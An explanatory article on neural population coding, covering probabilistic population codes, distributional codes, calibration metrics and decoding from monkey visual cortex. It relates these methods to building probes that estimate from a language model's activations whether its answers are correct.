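# Decoding a Model's Uncertainty from Its Activations with Methods from Neural Population Coding

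## What it means to decode uncertainty, and how calibration is measured

Someone who oversees an AI model has to decide which of its answers to accept. The model can state how confident it is, but that statement comes from the same system as the answer and may also be wrong. The overseer could instead estimate an answer's reliability from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for more than two decades in the field of neural population coding, which studies how groups of neurons carry information together. They record brain activity and try to infer from it both what an animal or a person saw and how uncertain the brain was about it. Researchers have since tried parts of this approach on artificial neural networks. Nobody appears to have applied all of it to a language model in public use, so much of the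 case for doing so rests on analogy.

Language models often guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures this with a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Some models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which answered 58% of the questions correctly and so gave wrong answers to only about 5% of the whole test. The rate depends on whether a model answers or declines. A model that guesses might still report low confidence if asked, and the rate does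 not measure whether that confidence would be reliable.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Most of the neuroscience rests on Bayes' rule, a formula for combining earlier knowledge with new evidence. Suppose a monkey looks at a grating, a patch of parallel stripes. The stripes are vertical on half of the trials, tilt 10 degrees to the left on a quarter and tilt 10 degrees to the right on a quarter. These frequencies are the prior, the probability of each orientation before anyone looks at the evidence. An electrode then picks up a particular pattern of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. The experimenter knows from many earlier trials how often each orientation produces exactly this pattern.

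| Orientation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Vertical | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.55 |
| 10° right | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.36 |

The likelihood column gives the probability of the observed response under each orientation. These values, as a function of orientation, form the likelihood function. They need not add up to one, because they are probabilities of the same response under three different conditions. The experimenter gets the posterior, the probability of each orientation given the response, by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products, here 0.275. In symbols, p(s|r) ∝ p(s) × p(r|s), where s is the stimulus and r is the response. The posterior favours vertical even though the likelihood favours the right tilt, because vertical gratings were more common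 to begin with.

A posterior contains a best guess and a degree of doubt, which researchers usually summarise by its spread. The standard deviation here is about 6.2 degrees, down from 7.1 under the prior. An alternative is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is distributed over the options. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* that entropy ignores order, so two likely orientations give the same entropy whether they are close together or far apart. That is a drawback for orientations, but it means entropy still works for questions whose answers have no natural order, such as which city hosted a conference, where a standard deviation would make no sense.

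### From neurons to activations

A single neuron gives poor evidence about the stimulus, so experimenters record many at once and write their activity on one trial as a vector r, the population response. Each neuron has a tuning curve, which is its average response as a function of the stimulus. For example, a neuron might fire most for vertical stripes and less as the stripes tilt away from vertical. Its response varies around that average from trial to trial, even when the stimulus is the same.

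A model of this scatter, p(r|s), is an encoding model. Bayes' rule turns it into a decoder, a function that takes in recorded activity and returns an estimate or a distribution. Errors in the encoding model therefore carry over to the decoder. *Modelling the neural code in large populations of correlated neurons* reports that decoders built this way often do worse than models trained directly to recover the stimulus, which indicates that the encoding models miss something. A likely cause is correlated noise, the tendency of neurons to fluctuate together across repeats of the same stimulus.

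The counterpart of the population response in an artificial network is its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, often thousands of numbers long, to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream is convenient to study because everything one layer passes to later layers at that position goes through it.

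A decoder for activations goes by the name of probe. To build a simple one, researchers put many questions with known answers to the model, save the residual stream vector h at the end of each answer, and label the answer right or wrong. They then fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and check the result on questions that played no part in the fitting. The model itself does not change.

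The analogy with neurons is imperfect because a language model's activations are practically the same each time it processes the same text. A neuron responds differently each time the same image appears, and the neuroscience methods use that variability. In a language model, randomness enters later, when the program picks the next token. Activation vectors differ because the texts differ, so any "noise" in a probe's data is variation between questions and answers.

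### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose each answer comes with a probability that it is correct, either decoded by a probe or stated in the model's output. These probabilities can be good in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 are correct. They discriminate well if correct answers tend to get higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

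The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The table shows two confidence scores for each of 100 answers. To simplify the arithmetic, all answers in a bin have the same score.

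| Answers | Right | Share right | Score A | Gap for A | Score B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13 for score A and zero for score B. An overseer who accepted every answer with a score A of 0.95 would expect two or three errors in 50 but get ten.

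The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 68 right and 32 wrong answers make 2,176 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 1,060 of them and ties in 716, so the AUROC is (1,060 + 358) / 2,176, or about 0.65. Both scores have the same AUROC because they rank the answers in the same order.

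A score can also have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.68 for every answer has an ECE of zero on this set, since 68 of the 100 answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and it can't help an overseer choose between answers. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, and overconfidence on some answers in a bin can cancel underconfidence on others.

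Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. With a set of checked answers, an overseer could turn score A into score B by replacing each stated figure with the share of answers given that figure that were right. This fix only holds while new questions resemble those in the set. Relabelling the scores without changing their order cannot raise the AUROC, so discrimination is the more informative measure when researchers compare a probe with a language model's stated confidence.

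### Whose uncertainty, and about what

The posterior in the grating example describes how sure the experimenter can be about the orientation, given this recording and this prior. Walker and colleagues note that researchers typically avoid the choice of prior by assuming a flat one, which favours no value. With a flat prior, the same response would give the right tilt a probability of 0.50 and vertical 0.375, so the best guess would switch from vertical to right although nothing in the monkey's brain had changed. Recording more neurons would usually narrow the posterior, also without any change in the brain.

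The monkey's own uncertainty depends on the neural activity available to its brain and on the brain's assumptions about how images are produced, which may be simpler than the real process. Walker and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about the stimulus given the image and uncertainty given the neural response. An image can leave the orientation uncertain because it is ambiguous or because random pixels obscure the stripes. Neurons then add noise, so the response, which is all the brain has to work with, generally leaves more uncertainty than the image does.

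The brain area in question may also not be estimating orientation at all. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) argues for separating the stimulus that an experimenter defines from the variables in the brain's own model of the world. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, respond strongly to orientation, but they might represent how strongly certain small image elements are present. In that case, an experimenter who computed a distribution over orientations would be describing a quantity the area does not track.

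The probability that an answer is correct, which neuroscientists call decision confidence, differs from the posterior and its spread. It exists only once there is an answer, and it changes with the question. An observer with the posterior in the table should say vertical when asked which of the three orientations is present, and has a 55% chance of being right. The same observer should say no when asked whether the stripes tilt to the left, and has a 91% chance of being right, although the posterior and its spread are the same.

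A probe trained on right and wrong answers estimates, from outside the model, the probability that an answer is correct. It does not give a distribution over the answers the model might have given, and its success does not establish that the model makes its own estimate of correctness. Haefner and colleagues observe that even activity in the retina contains probabilistic information, since one can always apply Bayes' rule to it, but they count activity as a representation only if the brain uses it. Concluding that a system computes a posterior merely because an outside decoder can extract one could be called a "readout fallacy", though this is not an established term. An outside estimate may be enough for accepting or rejecting answers, as long as it stays accurate when the questions change.

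### Searching for uncertainty and decoding it

Walker and colleagues sort the brain experiments by whether researchers assume anything about how neurons encode the stimulus. In what they call the correlational approach, researchers use some feature of the stimulus or behaviour as a proxy for uncertainty and search for brain activity that varies with it. Their example is an experiment by Vilares and colleagues with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. On each trial, participants saw a cloud of dots and had to report the location of its hidden source, which was less certain when the dots were more scattered. The experimenters tested every voxel, the small block of tissue that makes up one unit of an fMRI image, and found activity related to the scatter in the early visual cortex.

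The code-driven approach starts from an explicit model of p(r|s). For example, researchers might assume that each voxel has a tuning curve for orientation, with noise that follows a particular distribution. They fit this model to recordings, invert it with Bayes' rule, and take the spread of the resulting distribution as the decoded uncertainty. Because the fitting uses only stimuli and responses, they can test the decoded uncertainty against a separate measure, such as the confidence that participants report.

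That test is fairly strict because a code-driven study has only one decoded quantity that can follow the measure, while a correlational study succeeds if activity in any one of many brain regions follows it. However, the code-driven approach can find uncertainty only where the brain also represents the stimulus, and its positive results come mostly from sensory areas. Correlational studies have found signs of uncertainty in areas more closely tied to decisions and reports, including the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

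Both approaches have to deal with confounds. Faint stripes are harder to judge, so a neuron that only responds to contrast will correlate with uncertainty about orientation. Walker and colleagues ask that the signal meet three criteria: specificity (it still follows uncertainty when contrast is fixed), invariance (it does not change with features irrelevant to uncertainty), and functionality (behaviour depends on it). The code-driven approach allows an unusually clean test of specificity and functionality together. Experimenters can hold the image constant, decode a slightly different uncertainty on each trial because the neurons are noisy, and test whether the decoded value still predicts what the subject does.

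The usual probe on a language model is correlational by these definitions. Walker and colleagues count classifiers trained to predict uncertainty from brain activity as correlational, and a probe trained on right and wrong answers is much the same. It is open to the same kind of confound. Models probably know less about obscure people than about famous ones, so a probe that only detected obscure names could reach a respectable AUROC on a mixed set of questions and then fail on a set in which everyone was equally obscure. The fixed-image check is harder to apply to language models, because identical text produces identical activations. The nearest substitute is to sample several different answers to one question and test whether the probe can tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

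## Probabilistic population codes: how spike counts can carry a likelihood

One response model for code-driven decoding comes from the probabilistic population code (PPC) of Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (2006), they argued that the activity of cortical neurons varies in a way that lets a single population response specify a whole likelihood function. Because responses vary from trial to trial, a given response is compatible with several stimuli, some more than others, and Ma and colleagues treat those degrees of compatibility as the brain's representation of its uncertainty. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, describe the scheme as a break with the older view of neural variability as a nuisance.

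### From spike counts to a likelihood

In a population of neurons that respond to an object's direction, neuron i fires r_i spikes in a short time window. Its mean count for direction s is g f_i(s), where the tuning curve f_i(s) describes how the neuron's mean count varies with direction and the gain g scales the response of the whole population. The gain might be higher for a bright object than for a dim one.

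Spike counts in the cortex roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The probability of r_i spikes is then

p(r_i|s) = e^(−g f_i(s)) × (g f_i(s))^(r_i) / r_i!

If the neurons vary independently, the probability of the whole response is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(r|s) = Σ r_i log f_i(s) − g Σ f_i(s) + terms without s

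The middle term is the total expected activity. If the tuning curves cover the range of directions evenly, this total is the same for every direction and makes no difference when one compares them. That leaves

log p(r|s) = Σ r_i log f_i(s) + constant

The log-likelihood of each direction is therefore a weighted sum of spike counts, where each neuron's weight is the logarithm of its tuning curve at that direction. With a flat prior, exponentiating these sums and scaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior.

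*Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, published by Jazayeri and Movshon in May 2006, presents the same weighted sum. It shows how a simple network could compute the sum, with one output neuron for each possible stimulus value. Jazayeri and Movshon applied it to MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to motion. The logarithm of a typical tuning curve there is close to a cosine, so a spike from a neuron that prefers leftward motion raises the likelihood of leftward motion, lowers that of rightward motion and has no effect on that of upward or downward motion. Their derivation leaves out correlations between neurons. They argued that these correlations change from stimulus to stimulus, so it would be hard to correct for them without already knowing the stimulus.

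The result becomes simpler still if each tuning curve is Gaussian, with its peak at s_i and width σ. The logarithm of the curve is then −(s − s_i)²/2σ², and the likelihood is also Gaussian, with

mean = Σ r_i s_i / Σ r_i and variance = σ² / Σ r_i

Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998) had already derived these two formulas in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, but considered them inadequate for reasons given below. The best estimate is the average of the neurons' preferred directions, weighted by spike count. The spread depends only on the total number of spikes, which is on average proportional to the gain. The variance is therefore inversely proportional to the gain, and quadrupling the number of spikes halves the standard deviation.

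### Adding responses multiplies likelihoods

Suppose someone hears and sees the same object. Sound alone indicates a direction of 86 degrees with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and sight alone indicates 92 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Each sense has its own population of neurons, and both populations have the same tuning curves, which are 20 degrees wide. The table gives invented spike counts that match these estimates. Neurons with preferred directions farther away than those listed do not fire.

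| Preferred direction | 46° | 66° | 86° | 106° | 126° | Total spikes | Decoded mean | Decoded SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 25 | 86 | 4 |
| Sight | 3 | 17 | 37 | 33 | 10 | 100 | 92 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 21 | 48 | 41 | 10 | 125 | 90.8 | 1.8 |

If the two cues are independent, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying their likelihoods, which means adding their logarithms. Here the logarithms are weighted sums of spike counts with the same weights, so adding the spike counts neuron by neuron is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. The gains are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the combined gain is five times the gain for sound alone, and the variance falls from 16 to 16/5, or 3.2.

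The standard rule for combining two Gaussian estimates gives the same result. It weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which here gives weights of 0.2 for sound and 0.8 for sight. A brain that kept only the two estimates would have to work out new weights whenever the light faded or the room became noisy. Adding the spike counts avoids this, because a less reliable cue produces fewer spikes and so counts for less. The two populations can have different tuning curves, provided that the log tuning curves of both are weighted sums of the same set of functions. Each population then needs its own fixed connection weights, but these still do not depend on reliability.

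The log-posterior equals the log-prior plus the log-likelihood, up to a constant, so a network could include a prior by adding a fixed pattern of activity. In the example, a prior centred on 80 degrees with a standard deviation of 10 has the same effect as four extra spikes centred on 80 degrees, and would move the estimate from 90.8 to about 90.5. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) describes the classic PPC as a scheme in which early sensory areas carry only the likelihood and later areas compute the posterior. Whether early areas work this way is still an open question.

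Neurons do not add spike counts exactly, so Ma and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated network of integrate-and-fire neurons, simplified cells that accumulate input until they reach a threshold and then fire. Two input layers of 252 neurons each, with nearly Poisson variability, fed an output layer of 1,008 excitatory and 252 inhibitory neurons. The cues pointed to 89.5 and 95.5 degrees. Each cue had one of six gains, from 3 to 18 spikes per second, and the researchers ran 1,008 trials for each of the 36 combinations. The mean and variance of the output estimates were close to the Bayesian prediction throughout, including in networks whose input layers had different tuning widths.

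This test measured variance as the scatter of the estimates across trials. Ma and colleagues could not directly measure the likelihood function of 1,008 correlated neurons. The simulation therefore supports the claim that the estimates were near-optimal, but it is weaker evidence that each response carried the right amount of uncertainty.

### What the neurons' variability has to look like

Independent Poisson neurons are only one case in which the argument works. The general condition is

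p(r|s,g) = φ(r,g) exp(h(s)·r)

Here h(s) is a list of weights, one for each neuron, that changes with the stimulus. For independent Poisson neurons, h_i(s) is log f_i(s). The factor φ depends on the response and the gain but not on the stimulus, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is proportional to p(s) exp(h(s)·r). A decoder can then use the same weights at any gain. Researchers call variability of this kind "Poisson-like".

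The condition restricts how neurons may vary. Let f(s,g) now be the list of mean responses, including the gain, and let Σ(s,g) be their covariance matrix, which contains each neuron's variance and the tendency of each pair to fluctuate together. Differentiating the mean response with respect to the stimulus gives

f′(s,g) = Σ(s,g) h′(s), or h′(s) = Σ(s,g)⁻¹ f′(s,g)

Doubling the gain doubles f′. The weights stay the same if the covariance matrix doubles too, so variances and covariances should grow in proportion to the mean. The Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean, should then not change with gain. It can differ from one, the value for Poisson neurons, and the neurons may be correlated. The condition also implies that a response of zero spikes leaves the posterior equal to the prior, which is true for evenly spaced tuning curves of the same shape.

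Gaussian noise of fixed variance fails the test. Suppose each response equals g f_i(s) plus noise whose variance v doesn't depend on the gain g. The probability of the response then contains the factor exp(−|r − g f(s)|²/2v). Expanding the square gives a term g f(s)·r/v, so the weights are h(s) = g f(s)/v and depend on the gain. The best combination of two such responses is g₁r₁ + g₂r₂. A network would have to estimate both gains on every trial and change its connection weights to match, which Poisson-like variability makes unnecessary.

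Recordings fit the condition only roughly. Echeveste and Lengyel cite evidence that Fano factors and covariance patterns change when a stimulus appears or its contrast changes, and they doubt that real tuning curves are shifted copies of one another. For them, the critical question is whether a fixed weighted sum of activity can still recover the stimulus when other things vary. Experiments have confirmed that it can, but only when at most one unwanted variable, such as contrast, changes. Echeveste and Lengyel also point to rival theories that do not need this property, including sampling codes, in which activity at each moment is one random draw from the posterior.

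Responses to combined cues are not always the sum of the responses to each cue either. *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* describes neurons in MSTd, a cortical area that receives visual signals and vestibular signals from the organs of balance. These neurons add the two inputs, but divisive normalisation, which scales down each response according to the population's overall activity, makes the combined response weaker than the sum. In another area, VPS, the combined response is weaker than the response to vestibular input alone.

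In the example above, scaling the 125 spikes down to 80 would leave the estimate at 90.8 degrees, but a decoder with unchanged weights would give a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 1.8. New weights could correct for this if the scaling were predictable. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against literal addition than against a linear log-likelihood in general.

### Removing an unwanted variable

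Changes in gain are harmless in a PPC because they leave h(s) alone. Other variables change which neurons respond. Echeveste and Lengyel's examples include the phase of a grating (where its stripes fall), the size of the opening through which it is visible, and the identity of an object. To remove an unwanted variable n, one has to average over its possible values, an operation called marginalisation:

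p(r|s) = ∫ p(n) p(r|s,n) dn

Even if log p(r|s,n) is a weighted sum of spike counts for every value of n, the logarithm of the average of p(r|s,n) over n generally is not, so adding responses is generally no longer enough.

A change of coordinates requires the network to combine gains differently. An object's direction relative to the head is the direction of the eyes plus the object's position relative to the eyes. If the standard deviations of these two quantities are 4 and 2, the variance of their sum is 16 + 4 = 20, so the result is less certain than either. Because gain is inversely proportional to variance, the output gain has to be g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂). For gains of 1 and 4 this gives 0.8, whereas combining two cues about the same quantity gave 5.

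The formula has a product in the numerator, which is a quadratic nonlinearity, and a sum in the denominator, which is divisive normalisation. Beck, Latham and Pouget (2011) found in *Marginalization in neural circuits with divisive normalization* that networks with these two operations come close to optimal marginalisation in a wide range of tasks. The result assumes constant Fano factors and tuning curves whose shape does not change with gain.

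Explicit division may not be necessary. *Beyond Divisive Normalization* (2025) argues that it is not well understood how the brain would carry out division, and that existing models do not scale to problems with many variables. It proposes instead a multilayer network of purely additive units, trained on exact Bayesian solutions to combine senses that use different coordinates. The network approximated optimal inference and behaved similarly to neurons in the ventral intraparietal area. But its training depended on those exact solutions, so the brain would need another way to learn the same operation.

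### Codes that are linear in probability

In a PPC, uncertainty arises because several stimuli could have caused the same noisy response. Zemel and colleagues addressed uncertainty that exists before the neurons add their own noise. For example, a rat may not know which of two places it is in, and cells that prefer each place might then be active together.

Suppose the two places are at −2 and 2 on a line, the tuning curves have a width of 0.3, and the cells that prefer each place fire ten spikes for each place. The Gaussian formulas then give a distribution centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so nearly all the probability is near a place where the rat has no reason to think it is. The formulas also cannot give a distribution wider than the tuning curves, because a single spike already reduces the variance to σ². Counting spikes for longer would narrow the distribution further,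 even if the rat learned nothing new.

Some of these limits come from the Gaussian tuning curves. With a sufficiently varied set of functions in h(s), a PPC can approximate almost any posterior, but a particular set of tuning curves may not produce the right one. When Zemel and colleagues added a constant baseline rate to their tuning curves, the decoded distribution then had two peaks, but both were much too narrow.

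They proposed that a neuron's average activity reflects the whole distribution:

average r_i = ∫ p(x) f_i(x) dx

Cells for both places then fire at about half strength when the rat judges the two equally likely. In simulations with 50 units, a nonlinear decoder that searched for the distribution behind the activity recovered distributions with either one or two peaks. A linear decoder, which added up a fixed bump for each unit in proportion to its activity, worked for broad distributions but blurred any that were narrower than the bumps.

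Vértes and Sahani (2018), in *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models*, developed this idea for machine learning under the name distributed distributional code (DDC). Each unit's activity is the expected value of some function T_i of an unknown quantity z:

r_i = E[T_i(z)]

An expected value is a sum of a function's values weighted by their probabilities, so activity in a DDC is linear in probability. This makes other expected values easy to read out. If a function f(z), such as the reward for an action, is approximately Σ α_i T_i(z), then E[f(z)] ≈ Σ α_i r_i, with the same weights α_i. Recovering the whole distribution is harder, because many distributions share the same finite set of expected values. Vértes and Sahani choose the one with the highest entropy, but calculating its density is generally intractable.

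A network can learn such a code by ordinary regression. Vértes and Sahani drew pairs of hidden values and observations from a model of the data, and trained a network to predict T_i(z) from the observation by minimizing squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error is the expected value of T_i(z) given the observation, which is what the code requires. The method outperformed leading alternatives of the time on synthetic data, patches of natural images and handwritten digits. These results show that artificial networks can use the code, but they are not evidence about whether brains do.

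The two cues from the earlier example show how a DDC differs from a PPC. Suppose one DDC unit represents the expected value of z and another represents that of z². Their activities are 86 and 7,412 (86² plus the variance of 16) for sound, and 92 and 8,468 for sight. Averaging the activities across the two cues gives 89 and 7,940, which corresponds to a mean of 89 and a standard deviation of about 4.4. This is right for someone who thinks only one of the senses can be trusted and has no idea which. Adding the responses in a PPC gave a mean of 90.8 and a standard deviation of 1.8, which is right for someone who trusts both senses.

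A DDC also reverses which operations are easy and which are hard. If it represents an unwanted variable together with the stimulus, removing that variable takes only a weighted sum that ignores it. Multiplying likelihoods to combine evidence needs a nonlinear operation.

### What each format implies for a linear decoder

For a PPC, the log-odds between two stimuli are linear in activity:

log [p(s₁|r) / p(s₂|r)] = (h(s₁) − h(s₂))·r + log [p(s₁) / p(s₂)]

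The logistic probe described earlier has the same form. Its weights w correspond to h(s₁) − h(s₂), and its constant b to the log-ratio of the priors. With more than two options, the decoder computes a weighted sum for each, exponentiates the sums, and divides each exponential by their total. Language models use this same operation, called softmax, as their last step in assigning probabilities to the next token, so the log-probabilities of tokens are linear in the final activations, up to a constant shared by all tokens. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether the same activations also carry the probability that a whole answer is correct, and in what format.

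For a DDC, the matching decoder is linear regression, with no exponentiation. It can estimate a probability directly, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a function that equals one when the event happens and zero otherwise. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the available T_i can approximate that function, and the estimate can fall below zero or rise above one.

Choosing the wrong form of decoder can damage calibration without affecting discrimination. Suppose a single activation equals the log-odds that an answer is right and takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correct probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. A straight line fitted to these five points gives 0.77 instead of 0.88 at an activation of 2, and 1.04 instead of 0.98 at 4. The AUROC is unaffected because the line keeps the answers in the same order. With many activations, fitting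 a decoder of the wrong form may also produce different weights and rank the answers differently.

A good fit does not show which format a network uses. Between probabilities of about 0.2 and 0.8, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so both decoders could perform about equally well on answers in that range. Experimenters can avoid assuming a format by training a more flexible, nonlinear decoder, as Edgar Walker and colleagues did in 2020 with recordings from monkey visual cortex.

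## Monkey visual cortex: decoded likelihoods that predict single choices

Edgar Walker, James Cotton, Wei Ji Ma and Andreas Tolias tested whether a likelihood function decoded from a monkey's visual cortex could help predict the monkey's choice on the same trial. In *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (2020), they recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of two macaques while the animals sorted gratings into two categories. The best choice depended on how uncertain the monkeys were about the grating's orientation, although the monkeys did not report their confidence.

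### A task in which uncertainty changes the answer

On each trial, a program picked one of two categories at random and drew an orientation from that category's distribution. Both distributions were Gaussian with the same mean, but one had a standard deviation of 3 degrees and the other 15 degrees. The monkey saw a grating with the chosen orientation and then looked at one of two coloured targets to indicate the category. An orientation close to the mean probably came from the narrow category, and one far from it almost certainly came from the wide category.

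If the categories had been left and right tilts, the best answer would have depended only on the side of vertical on which the monkey's estimate fell. Uncertainty would have affected its chance of being right, but not which answer was better. With two distributions around the same mean, uncertainty affects the answer too. Suppose the monkey's estimate x, measured from the shared mean, has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Estimates then have a variance of v₁ = σ² + 3² in the narrow category and v₂ = σ² + 15² in the wide one, and "narrow" is the better answer when

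x² < ln(v₂/v₁) × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

The boundary moves outward as σ grows, because a poor estimate can be far from the mean even when the grating came from the narrow category.

| SD of the error | Best boundary | Probability of "narrow" if the estimate is 8° from the mean | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 6.3° | 0.29 | Wide |
| 5° | 8.9° | 0.55 | Narrow |
| 10° | 13.4° | 0.59 | Narrow |

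The best answer for an estimate of 8 degrees therefore depends on how reliable the estimate is. A monkey that used one boundary on every trial would make more mistakes than one that adjusted the boundary to its uncertainty. The experimenters changed the uncertainty by varying the contrast of the gratings, but they were most interested in how neural noise changes the uncertainty when the contrast stays the same.

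### Replacing Poisson assumptions with a learned decoder

Walker, Cotton and colleagues recorded from up to 96 electrode channels at once, over 110,695 trials with one monkey and 192,631 with the other. They had to turn each trial's spike counts into a likelihood function. One option was the weighted sum for independent Poisson neurons, but earlier recordings had shown how much its assumptions can reduce accuracy.

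In *Decoding the activity of neuronal populations in macaque primary visual cortex*, Graf, Kohn and colleagues (2011) recorded five populations of 40 to 74 neurons in three anaesthetised monkeys. They presented gratings that drifted in 72 directions and compared two decoders. Both computed the log-likelihood as a weighted sum of spike counts plus an offset. The Poisson decoder took its weights from the neurons' tuning curves. The empirical decoder learned its weights from the recordings with a support vector machine, an algorithm that found boundaries between the responses to neighbouring directions. In one population of 60 neurons, the peak of the likelihood function matched the stimulus on 90% of trials with the empirical decoder and on 62% with the Poisson decoder.

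Part of the difference came from correlated noise. Graf and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses across repeats of the same stimulus, which removed the correlations without changing any neuron's own statistics. An empirical decoder trained on the shuffled responses was right on only 64% of the original trials. In a finer test, they measured the smallest difference between two orientations that a decoder could distinguish 75% of the time using 20 neurons. This threshold was 2.6 degrees for the full empirical decoder, 3.7 degrees for the one trained without correlations and 6.0 degrees for the Poisson decoder. Correlations therefore explain only some of the Poisson decoder's errors. Graf and colleagues suggest that strong responses may also vary less than a Poisson distribution predicts.

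The learned weights were almost the same at high and low contrast, provided that the offset could change. This is encouraging for probabilistic population codes, which require such stable weights. The offset takes the place of the total expected activity, which is rarely the same for every orientation in a sample of a few dozen neurons.

Graf and colleagues measured how well their decoders recovered the stimulus, which is a weak test of decoded uncertainty because a likelihood function can peak in the right place and still have the wrong width. Suppose 60 neurons had identical tuning curves and each pair had a noise correlation of 0.17, the average in these recordings. The correlations would make the variance of their mean response about 11 times larger, so a decoder that assumed independence would make the standard deviation about 3.3 times too small. Real neurons have varied tuning curves,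 and Graf and colleagues found that correlations could improve decoding, but an error in the assumed noise can still distort the decoded width.

Walker, Cotton and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the relationship between spike counts and orientation. For each response r, the network computes a number a(θ) for every possible orientation θ. The following formula combines these numbers with p(θ), the known frequency of each orientation in the experiment:

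p(θ|r) = p(θ) e^(a(θ)) / Σ p(θ′) e^(a(θ′))

Training raises the average log probability that this formula gives to the true orientation. That average is highest when the formula gives the correct posterior. The formula already includes the prior, so e^(a(θ)) must then be proportional to the likelihood p(r|θ).

This method does not require anyone to specify how the neurons vary or what shape the likelihood function has. The network can learn correlations between neurons, and the likelihood can be lopsided or have several peaks. However, training needs a lot of data. In their 2023 review, Walker and colleagues observe that researchers with smaller datasets have to constrain the likelihood's shape.

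The network learned only from spike counts and orientations, so the monkeys' choices remained a separate test of the decoded uncertainty.

### Predicting choices with and without changing uncertainty

The researchers built two models of how a monkey might use the decoded likelihood. In the full-likelihood model, the monkey uses the whole function from each trial. To judge a category C, it averages the likelihood over the orientations that the category can produce:

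p(r|C) = Σ p(r|θ) p(θ|C)

An ideal observer would choose the category with the larger result. Monkeys have biases and sometimes respond carelessly, so the researchers also gave the model a few parameters that they fitted to the monkeys' choices.

The fixed-uncertainty model was the same, except that its likelihood function kept one shape and only moved left or right from trial to trial. The researchers analysed each contrast in each session separately, so this shape could still match the average uncertainty at that contrast. The comparison therefore tested whether the monkey tracks how reliable its estimate is on each trial, in addition to knowing how reliable its estimates usually are at that contrast.

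The researchers scored each model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the monkey's actual choices. This sum is a log-likelihood, but it concerns choices rather than orientations. The full-likelihood model scored higher by about 1,100 for one monkey and 1,130 for the other.

With so many trials, differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement per trial was small. It averaged about 0.010 for the first monkey and 0.006 for the second, so the typical probability given to the actual choice rose by about 1% and 0.6%. A small effect is expected in this task. If the standard deviation of the error varied between 4 and 6 degrees at one contrast, the best boundary would move between about 8.0 and 9.8 degrees. Only about 8% of estimates would fall in that range, and on all other trials both models would favour the same answer.

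To estimate how large the improvement could have been, the researchers simulated choices with the fitted full-likelihood model and compared the two models on those choices. The gains were about 3,710 and 3,600, so the real gains were roughly 30% of what a monkey that followed the model exactly would have produced. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the recordings, since 96 channels pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons in V1. The monkeys may also have used a simpler rule than the model's, or relied on signals that did not come from the recorded neurons.

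### Shuffling the uncertainty while the stimulus stays the same

Trials with the same contrast still had different orientations, and this could have produced the gain even if the monkeys didn't use uncertainty. For example, the electrodes might have picked up more neurons tuned to some orientations than to others, which would make the decoded likelihoods narrower for those orientations. Since the monkeys' choices also depended on orientation, the shape of the likelihood could then help predict choices just by adding information about which grating was on the screen.

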